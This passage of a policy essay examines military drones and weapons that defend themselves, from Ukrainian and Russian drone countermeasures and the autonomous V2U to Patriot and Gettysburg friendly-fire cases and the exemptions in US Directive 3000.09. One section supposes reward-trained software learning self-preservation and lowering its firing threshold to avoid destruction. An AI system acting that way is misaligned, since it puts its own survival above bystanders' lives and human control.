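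DeViro's head of software was more cautious, calling the system "not a panacea" in Ukrainska Pravda's *Leleka-100 reconnaissance drones now equipped to evade Russian interceptor drones* (2026). The makers and soldiers Yan interviewed expect the system to work less well as Russian crews adapt, because Ukrainian crews have already adapted to the Russian cameras. Designers can also choose not to automate evasion. The Raybird, another Ukrainian drone, detects interceptors but only warns its operator to evade, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukrainian drone maker Skyeton introduces anti-interceptor capability for ISR operations*.

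Evasion is more dangerous to civilians when the drone carries a bomb. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov's report of 30 April that Shahed-type drones had begun to dodge interceptors. A Shahed destroys itself when it hits its target, so dodging an interceptor only preserves it long enough to attack, and people near the target may die as a result.

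Some Russian drones now act against the interceptor itself. Euromaidan Press' *Russian forces enhance reconnaissance UAVs with electronic warfare against anti-aircraft drones* describes a small device that detects an approaching interceptor's video signal and jams it for 60 seconds at a time. In September 2026, Beskrestnov reported that Russian reconnaissance drones were also firing nets. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026) suggests that the operator watches through a rear camera and decides whether to dodge or fire the net.

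The net gun is return fire, but it hardly tests restraint. An operator who misjudges a target may bring down a friendly drone, which has nobody aboard. Such mistakes should also be fairly rare, because most things that fly straight at a reconnaissance drone above the front are hostile. At the checkpoint, by contrast, most cars that come too close are harmless, and all of them have people inside.

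### Missiles on drones and boats

On 1 December 2025, photographs appeared of a downed Russian Geran-2 drone with a Soviet-era R-60 heat-seeking missile mounted on its nose. The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Ukraine hunts these drones with helicopters and planes, and its military intelligence service thinks Russia added the missile to threaten those aircraft, according to Kyiv Post's *Intel*.

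Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drone probably sends live video to an operator, who can authorise a launch. Once launched, the missile homes in on heat by itself. The War Zone's *Russian Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drones Now Armed With Air-To-Air Missiles* (2025) calls human control "a near certainty" but doubts that the combination works well, because the drone is slow and clumsy and may have trouble finding an aircraft. In January 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor drone shot down another Geran-2 carrying an R-60, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Used Shahed Drone Armed With R-60 Air-to-Air Missile for Second Time* (2026), and an interceptor had destroyed the first one too. The missile was not much use against these small interceptors, which had no crew to deter.

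The missile might protect other drones even if it hits nothing. Helicopter pilots cannot know in advance which Geran-2s carry one, so fitting missiles to a few drones could make pilots wary of them all. Q-ships had a similar effect on German submarine captains, who learned to distrust ships that looked harmless.

Ukraine has armed its sea drones for much the same reason, since Russia sends aircraft to destroy them. In December 2024 Ukraine said that one of its boats had shot down a Russian helicopter. On 2 May 2025 it claimed to have shot down two Su-30 fighter jets near the Russian port of Novorossiysk. Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Magura-7 boats had used American-designed AIM-9 missiles. He said that the crew of one jet had survived and that, according to preliminary reports, the other crew had died.

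The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) could not verify Budanov's account. Russian commentators acknowledged the loss of one jet, and Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* counts at least one. Ukrainian intelligence valued each Su-30 at about $50 million, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in historic strike* (2025). Budanov described an operation by his own agency's forces and did not mention software that chose the targets.

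The attack may have been an ambush rather than self-defence, even though the weapons used can protect a boat. Vladislav Shurygin, a Russian military commentator, said the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it". The Russian blog Two Majors responded by urging Russia to attack the boats with small drones instead of planes. The boats' missiles would then have no crews to threaten.

Anti-handling devices on mines are a much older form of self-protection and need no operator. The device sets off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it, which makes a minefield harder for enemy soldiers to clear. It responds only to the disturbance, so it can also kill a deminer, or a civilian who picks up the mine years after the war. It has no firing threshold in the sense used for the checkpoint, because it does not estimate whether the person is hostile. An engineer who wanted to stop people from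 stealing the checkpoint robot could add a similar device quite cheaply, but it would pose the same danger to a curious child.

### Why American Reapers went unprotected

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force fitted some Predator drones with Stinger missiles for use against aircraft, because Iraqi forces were harassing the drones. In 2002 one Predator fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 that was trying to shoot it down. The jet survived, but according to The War Zone, the Iraqis reportedly made no further attempts to destroy American drones. The invasion began the following year, so any deterrent effect was tested only briefly.

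General Atomics developed a milder form of self-protection for the Predator's successor, the Reaper. Its Self-Protection Pod weighs 175 kilograms and hangs under the aircraft. The pod detects missiles by radar signals or heat and, according to General Atomics' *Self-Protection Pod*, releases decoys automatically. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Completes Self-Protection System Demo on MQ-9* (2021) reports that a Reaper tracked missile threats and deployed its countermeasures in a test on 28 October 2020.

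Three years later, no American Reaper carried the pod. Dave Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, said the Air Force had not needed such protection because the United States had always controlled the airspace. But by then Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down a Reaper, and Russian pilots had harassed others and collided with one. Alexander said the pod might have prevented the loss near Yemen. He also told Defense One that if Reapers carried air-to-air missiles, the Russian pilot "would not be messing around with us anymore" (*General Atomics 'nears deal' to sell anti-missile pod for its Reaper drones*, 2023). Alexander was trying to sell the equipment, but his argument is the same one that led to the Stingers in 2002.

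In 2024 the company was developing another protective pod for the Reapers of US special operations forces, with flights planned for 2025 (AviationPros, *GA-ASI Developing New ABAD Pod for Battlefield Awareness and Defense*, 2024). But Houston Cantwell, a retired general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, said in April 2026 that "no one has ever felt that it was worth the investment" (Task & Purpose, *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*).

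By August the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers in its war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Some crashed after losing the link to their operators, and decoys would not have prevented those crashes.

A rough calculation shows why the Air Force might have declined the pods. If protection costs s and the machine costs M, it saves money only if it lowers the chance of losing the machine by more than

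s / M

The pod costs about $4 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the price of a Reaper at $30 million to $50 million, but the manufacturer confirmed a figure of about $16 million to Task & Purpose. To pay for itself, the pod has to lower the chance of losing the aircraft by 13 percentage points if a Reaper costs $30 million, or by 25 points if it costs $16 million.

The fleet had about 185 Reapers before the war, so pods for all of them would have cost $740 million. Saving 25 of the 45 lost aircraft would have covered that cost at the higher price of $30 million per Reaper, but even saving all 45 would not have covered it at the lower price. Alexander pointed out that the Air Force could buy fewer pods and attach them only for dangerous flights. Fifty pods would cost $200 million and pay for themselves by saving seven $30 million Reapers. These calculations leave out the cost of pods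 destroyed with their aircraft, and they hold only if the pod works in combat, which a test-range demonstration cannot establish.

The calculation changes when people are aboard, because the military may have to rescue them. After Iran shot down an F-15 in April 2026, President Trump said the rescue involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. The United States lost two transport aircraft worth more than $100 million each during the operation. Cantwell said he would much rather have "these robot planes get shot down" than mount such a rescue for one pilot.

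The losses seem to have changed what the Air Force wants to buy. Reaper production for the service ended in 2020, so it cannot replace the lost aircraft quickly. *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development* (McDonald, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Chris Niemi as saying that combat losses had accelerated plans for a replacement fleet that is "more attritable", meaning that its loss would be easier to accept. Officials expect a prototype to take roughly three years. At least in these plans, the Air Force has responded to the loss of expensive drones by looking for cheaper ones, although Pentagon policy would not require special review of a supervised gun that defended a drone against equipment.

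### Drones as ammunition

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to very cheap drones. In July 2025 the US Army was looking for companies to supply up to 10,000 attack drones within a year, at under $2,000 each. The whole order would cost at most $20 million, which is the price of five protection pods and less than the $30 million price of one Reaper. An Army colonel told Breaking Defense that his division wanted to treat such drones "as a type of ammunition" (*Hegseth orders military to 'unleash' use of small drones in new memo*).

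The Pentagon's accounting rules had discouraged this. If a small drone hit a tree or its battery died, the Army might open an investigation into the missing property, so some soldiers hesitated to switch their drones on. For those soldiers, L, the penalty for losing a drone, included its price and trouble with their superiors. Hegseth's memo reclassified small drones as consumable, which lowered L without changing the drones themselves.

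Cheap drones can also cost more to stop than to build. A Shahed costs roughly $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026), and early in the Iran war the United States was destroying them with missiles that cost about a million dollars each. An attack could therefore cost the United States more than Iran even when every drone failed. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that a Reaper had shot down aerial targets with guided rockets that cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, roughly the price of a Shahed.

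Designers still protect some cheap drones because protection can be cheap too. To be worth its price, a $500 sensor on a $2,000 reconnaissance drone must lower the chance of losing the drone by at least 25 percentage points over the time it is in use. The Leleka's evasion system should need a smaller reduction, since Yan reports that it hardly changes the aircraft's price. On a drone that explodes on impact, a sensor is worth adding only if it makes the drone more likely to reach its target.

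A drone's price is also a poor guide to how much a unit minds losing it. Yan cites a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne in which a drone crew said it had lost two aircraft in half an hour and did not have enough left. The crew's commanders temporarily called off reconnaissance flights in the area. A unit that receives one replacement a week may protect a cheap drone more carefully than a richer army protects an expensive one. Russia has moved towards cheaper reconnaissance drones while giving its attack drones escorts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's strike drones now fly with escorts*.

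A cheap drone does not need to shoot anyone to save itself, so its owner has little reason to give up the safety margin to protect it. It can still be a reckless weapon, because an attack drone with five minutes of battery left will probably be lost whether or not it hits anything, and an operator who waits loses the chance to use it. In the threshold formula, this pressure comes from rV, the fear of losing the target, rather than from qL.

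### How jamming removes the operator

On most drones, approval steps and abort commands work by radio, so jamming can disable both. The designer can have a jammed weapon hold its fire for lack of approval, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or find a target by itself. The last two options keep the weapon useful but weaken human control, even if nobody intended to make it less restrained.

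Jamming has been a serious problem in Ukraine. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. He predicted that drones guided by computer vision could reach 80 percent. At $2,000 per drone, each hit would cost $4,000 to $6,700 with manual control but $2,500 with an 80 percent hit rate. An army could therefore pay at least $3,200 for each guided drone without spending more per hit. If that forecast is right, even an army that treats its drones as ammunition could have a strong incentive to help them get past jamming.

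The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch. The operator picks a target on the screen, the drone stores its image, and the software follows the target even if it moves or the signal is lost. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked on this since at least mid-2023. It notes that these drones still need a person to distinguish one kind of target from another, so they are semi-autonomous.

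The abort command, however, stops working when the drone loses its signal. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its signal 500 metres from an army lorry. For the next 25 seconds nobody can call off the attack, even if a school bus stops beside the lorry. If jamming starts two kilometres away, the gap is 100 seconds. The scene may have changed since the operator approved the attack.

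An operator can keep control of a drone despite jamming if the drone trails a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Yan reports that Ukrainian forces attack Russian radars with drones of this kind. The operator can keep watching until impact, but the cable can snag and it limits the drone's range, so software is more attractive for longer missions.

Ukraine has mostly automated only parts of the process. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes AI that recognises targets, tracks them and navigates, but not full autonomy. The swarm near Bakhmut described by Castellanos-Jankiewicz would be an exception. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators manually selected the final groups of targets, but according to Just Security, the drones'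 software could adjust their course and prioritise targets after they lost their signal. The software might therefore choose which aircraft to hit within a group.

Automation has gone further against targets that carry no people. In June 2026 a Ukrainian system that automates 95 percent of the interception of a Shahed drone passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region, according to Богапов (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення*. *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"*, a Ukrainian news report from KP.UA, says the operator now only chooses the target. A mistake would usually just waste an interceptor, but an interceptor that hit a crewed aircraft or fell on a house could kill someone.

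### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U, a small attack drone, may already select targets without an operator. Russia has used it since early 2025, mainly in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

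The hardware is the best-documented part. Ukrainian specialists examined captured drones and found a Chinese minicomputer built around an American NVIDIA processor, which is powerful enough to run image-recognition software. This shows what the drones could do, but not whether their software chose targets on any particular flight or what level of confidence it required before attacking.

Sources disagree about whether Russia's V2U strike drone has a radio link to an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, April 2026) cites Ukrainian technical analysis indicating that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Ukrainian intelligence had earlier said that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals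 specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Russia may have removed the link in later versions, or fitted it only to some drones.

A missing radio would be strong evidence that nobody could approve or stop the final attack, but it would not prove that the drone selected its own target, because someone could have loaded a picture of a particular building or vehicle before launch. Bondar also relies on how V2Us behaved in combat, including using visual markings to coordinate in groups and apparently choosing their own targets. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that Russia continues to develop the drone despite civilian casualties.

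That wording seems about right, because most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage but also an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate. If the conclusion is correct, protecting the attack from jamming was enough to make Russia give up human approval. There is no sign that the V2U was designed to protect itself. It explodes on its target, so it has no use for firing back.

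### Self-preservation without instructions

Software trained to complete missions may also learn to avoid destruction without being told to, because a destroyed machine earns no more reward. Suppose engineers train the checkpoint robot by giving it one point for every hour it watches the road during a ten-hour shift and deducting 40 points for each innocent driver it kills. If it is destroyed after two hours, it loses the remaining eight points, so L is 8. With q at 0.5, its best threshold is 40 / (40 + 4), or 0.91. Training could equally reward reversing behind the barrier, if the simulation allows it. But if shooting is the only way to survive, the robot does best by firing more readily early in the shift than late, because with one hour left it has only one point to lose and its threshold rises to 0.99.

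## What goes wrong when weapons defend themselves automatically?

Armed forces have built weapons that can fire in defence without waiting for a person, mostly to stop missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, lists several that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. They include Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun; Aegis, a combat system for warships; and Patriot, a ground-based missile system. Patriot's mistakes are unusually well documented. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in less than two weeks, killing three airmen.

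### Why people give up the decision

A missile flying at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, covers ten nautical miles in 26 seconds. In that time a crew has to notice it, identify it and fire an interceptor, which then has to reach it. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has less than three seconds for each. A think-tank study described in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* proposed stopping most missiles at ranges of 10 to 40 nautical miles, and accepted that machines would make the decision.

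Hawley (2017) makes a similar concession in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has studied Patriot for more than 35 years, has become less optimistic about automation. He still thinks a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

The problem is worse for a vehicle under fire at close range. If a rocket takes half a second to arrive, nobody has time to approve a shot at it. An active protection system has to respond by itself, so the crew must consider the people standing nearby before switching it on.

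### From detection to firing

A Patriot battery goes through these steps:

1. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics.
2. The battery sends a coded radio signal asking whether the object is a friend or foe. A friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically.
3. The computer's conclusion appears as an icon on a screen. The crew compare it with anything else they know, such as reports of friendly flights.
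4. The crew check whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
6. The interceptor steers itself towards the target. An operator can still abort it in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks automation suited that job because the danger was extreme and there were few other objects at that altitude that the computer could mistake for a missile. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automating air defence, but he couldn't persuade Patriot's developers to be cautious.

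### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado with a crew of two was beginning its descent to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the friend-or-foe signal, so they fired, killing both airmen instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

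The first error was in Patriot's software, which classified a jet coming in to land as an anti-radiation missile. The jet matched the software's criteria, which covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The friend-or-foe check should have corrected this error, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew had little outside information, not that the software decided to fire. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational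 Risk*, confirms that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator approved the shot.

The inquiry also blamed the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general, but not spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

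According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The crew had reason to believe that waiting could kill them, but it would probably have saved the Tornado, because in the inquiry's view the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

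Another incident suggests what harm a hit on the battery might have done. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired at it after its radar locked on to his jet. He destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. A hit elsewhere in the battery might have killed its crew, and losing a radar can leave the troops it protects exposed to missiles. Still, this attack did less harm than the earlier mistaken attempt to prevent one, which killed two people.

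American Patriot batteries fired on 11 supposed targets in that war. Nine were ballistic missiles, one was the Tornado and one did not exist. Patriot's self-defence against anti-radiation missiles therefore stopped no real attack and killed two allies. Narrower criteria for firing would not have let any real attack through in that war, though they might have done so if Iraq had fired an anti-radiation missile that nobody knew it had.

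### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This delay was meant to give commanders a second look.

On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile, but the signal was false, probably caused by interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battery was in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

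According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found nothing, and locked on to the jet because it was nearby. In his 2007 report, he wrote instead that Patriot had misclassified the jet itself as a missile. Scharre writes that investigators still did not know why the interceptor hit the jet.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The false signal came from the equipment, but the Army had also given its officers an automatic mode that left them few chances to intervene. The standby rule added a human step without ensuring that the person taking that step knew its effect. The checkpoint robot could have the same problem if its operator released a safety catch to get ready and the software treated that as permission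 to fire.

### What the Army and Air Force changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of combat, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

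Unlike in the cases where opponents exploited restraint, wrongful deaths here led commanders to demand more restraint, even though it left batteries less able to protect themselves. But the Air Force was protecting its own pilots and those of its allies. An army whose robot shoots a foreign driver may have less reason to change.

The U.S. Army also made more lasting changes. In a December 2004 statement, it mentioned new hardware, software and tactics. Hawley reports that crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

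After these measures, crews still made similar mistakes too often when the Army tested new Patriot software, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Ten years later, he wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also found that training was still too short for such a complex system. He argues that the system is in effect fully automatic if its crew cannot tell when the computer is wrong.

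### The USS Gettysburg

The US Navy had a similar accident in the Red Sea in December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at an aircraft carrier's group, and the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence. The cruiser's crew mistook two American jets returning to the carrier for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the interceptor struck. The second interceptor missed, passing one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

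A person, not an automatic system, decided to shoot down the Navy F/A-18. But the captain of USS Gettysburg was relying on failing equipment, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's friend-or-foe system and the data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft had both broken down repeatedly. The Navy later found the same friend-or-foe software problem on other ships.

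*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training as well as failed equipment. The crew on watch wrongly believed that the identification systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled the jets "unknown". Calls to stop firing were ignored or went unheard. Seck reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

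The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human causes, citing too little joint training and crew members who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy replaced the captain, spent more than $55 million to fix Aegis and began 15 training initiatives.

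| Case | What went wrong with the equipment | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for recognising missiles, and no friend-or-foe reply | Trusted the classification and fired early |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False signal of a missile, and few chances to intervene in automatic mode | Readied the launchers without realising they would fire |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty friend-or-foe system and data link | Did not know about the faults, and missed or ignored calls to stop |

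The US military had earlier warnings, including one in 1988, when its cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley wrote in a 2007 report that specialists widely discussed the Vincennes as an example of how people and automated systems can fail together, but he found no mention of it in the Army's studies of how crews worked with Patriot.

Taking automation out of air defence would not end friendly fire, because people can also make such mistakes from a cockpit. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but TWZ relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 4 December an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force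 F-16 in the Middle East through what the military called "incorrect targeting".

### How danger shortens the decision

The Tornado case shows most clearly how a threat to a weapon can weaken its restraint. The supposed missile was heading for the battery, so the crew had little time to look for more evidence. Their rules also let them fire in self-defence, although the battery's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Because their own lives seemed to be at risk, they had reason to fire on weaker evidence.

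The other two cases fit this explanation less well. The officer who readied the launchers was responding to a supposed ballistic missile, and the Gettysburg was protecting a carrier as well as itself. Protecting other people can create the same urgency, as it would if a robot were guarding a barracks.

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects its mistake. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it has, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A battery that fires at a new target every 30 seconds could make ten mistakes in five minutes, but one or two if a supervisor takes 30 seconds to stop it.

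Scharre argues that human operators are valuable partly because they can keep a mistake from being repeated. They failed to prevent either Patriot accident, but they regained control afterwards. A fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down more jets whenever the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown recurred. But people can also repeat a mistake before anyone corrects it, as the Gettysburg's crew did when they fired at a second jet.

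Software also makes the same mistake more likely to happen in many places. Soldiers who misjudge cars will probably do so in different ways, but robots with the same fault may all shoot at the same kind of harmless car. Scharre warns that an opponent who discovers such a fault could exploit it across a whole force.

Strict certainty requirements may not catch these faults. Scharre describes a study in which researchers gave image-recognition software patterns that looked like static to people. The software identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, enough to meet even the checkpoint robot's threshold of 0.98.

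Better testing can make such failures rarer, but Scharre does not think it can eliminate them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and people will have too little time to intervene. The Tornado shootdown required a bad classification, a failed identification check and a trusting crew, each of which was manageable by itself.

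The theory is hard to disprove because any long period without an accident can be attributed to luck. It also does not predict how often accidents will happen, which a commander choosing between a human and an automatic defence most needs to know. Scharre accepts that automation can be more precise than people. He recommends combining humans and automation when there is time, and considers autonomous operation more useful against attacks too fast for human operators.

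### When automatic defence works

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the nine missiles caused no deaths or damage to coalition forces. If each missile would otherwise have killed one person, Patriot saved nine people, three times as many as it killed.

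Two of the Patriot batteries' 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down only about one for every 20,000. The board pointed out that with so many flights and about 60 batteries, even a very unlikely failure could cause a tragedy.

A crew should trust an alarm more when real threats are common relative to harmless aircraft. Suppose a system recognises every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 friendly flights, it gives about four false alarms. If there are also nine real missiles, almost a third of its alarms are false. If there are 900, fewer than one in 200 are. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy attacks but not Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Automation is therefore most useful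 in a heavy attack, when its alarms are also most likely to be right.

Designers can also reduce the number of harmless things a weapon might hit. Scharre's example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars track incoming fire, and its software marks out areas around friendly aircraft where the weapon must not shoot. An operator checks that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. Because the system guards a base, its operators can learn what normally flies there.

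Allowing a weapon to target only equipment works well against mortar rounds, which have nobody inside, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew and would not protect drivers at the checkpoint. The drivers' cars also cannot answer a friend-or-foe signal. A robot at the checkpoint that defended itself as automatically as a Patriot battery would therefore have to recognise an attack without some of the safeguards that failed to save the Tornado.

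## Which rules and designs could preserve restraint?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule for a robot like the one at the checkpoint. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons but exempts supervised guns that defend crewless vehicles against equipment. A gun that protects the robot might therefore get less scrutiny than one meant for attack.

### Two rounds of approval

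Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The first decision rests mostly on designs and plans, and the second on test results.

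For the checkpoint robot, the officials would first check that the design took account of risks to people who were not targets and allowed commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that the US government has deliberately kept that phrase vague because it thinks the right level depends on where a weapon operates. Before fielding, the officials would check that the tests had been realistic and had included what an opponent might do to the robot. Government lawyers would review the robot at both stages.

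A robot that any driver could ram or steal would probably do badly in those tests. The directive lets its engineers choose whether to respond with armour, a faster motor or a lower firing threshold. It gives no figure for the certainty required before a weapon fires, although it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The review may also miss a threshold that the army lowers later. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Suppose thieves learn to exploit the robot and the army cuts its threshold from 0.98 to 0.69. Both the software and the enemy's methods have changed, so the army might need new approval, but an official could call the change routine. The Pentagon's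 operational testing office can order tests to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. That need is most likely to arise in a war, when commanders are also losing machines.

### What the exemption allows

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The second exemption would probably cover a jammer that cuts an interceptor drone's video link. It would not cover Wood's robot that shoots to wound, because that robot targets people.

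The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that can kill, provided an operator supervises them:

| What the weapon defends | Permitted targets | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bases with people in them | Equipment | Time-critical, or large enough to swamp the defences |
| Crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Equipment | Time-critical, or large enough to swamp the defences |
| Deployed crewless vehicles and vessels | Equipment | Not specified |

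The last row, from paragraph 1.2.d(3), is in one respect the broadest of the three, because the attack need not be sudden or overwhelming. A gun on a crewed ship is exempt if it is meant to stop a salvo of missiles, while a gun on a crewless boat might be exempt even if it is meant to stop a slow tug from towing the boat away. The directive gives no reason for the difference, which is odd if the main justification for automatic defence is that people would die without it.

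The exemption does not cover a gun that selects people as targets. Scharre reads "materiel" as including vehicles, so if thieves drove up to the checkpoint robot with a lorry and a trailer, an exempt gun could be designed to shoot at the lorry but not at the men loading the robot. The driver would then have less protection than a thief standing beside the lorry. A gun whose purpose was to guard the road would also need review. At a checkpoint, though, that purpose is hard to separate from defending the robot, because a dangerous car threatens both.

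Exempt guns must still pass a legal review and realistic tests, and their operators need training. Officials must record why a gun qualifies, before development and again before fielding. Field commanders need senior approval to use it for anything outside the exemption. The Pentagon has therefore removed one layer of scrutiny from guns that might fire whenever a crewless vehicle is in danger, but it has not given them permission to do so.

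The value of the operator's supervision depends on the target. The operator must be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a boat's gun is firing at a series of drones, the operator can step in after the first mistake, and little harm is done. At the checkpoint, the first mistake may kill a family, and the operator would have only seconds to prevent it.

The operator must also be able to intervene when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Read literally, the directive would require a gun with only a radio link to stop shooting when the link went down. That would protect drivers, but an opponent could then disarm the robot with a jammer.

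### The rewrite and the Senate's draft

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It is therefore unknown whether the exemption for guns that defend crewless vehicles will stay as it is, grow or disappear.

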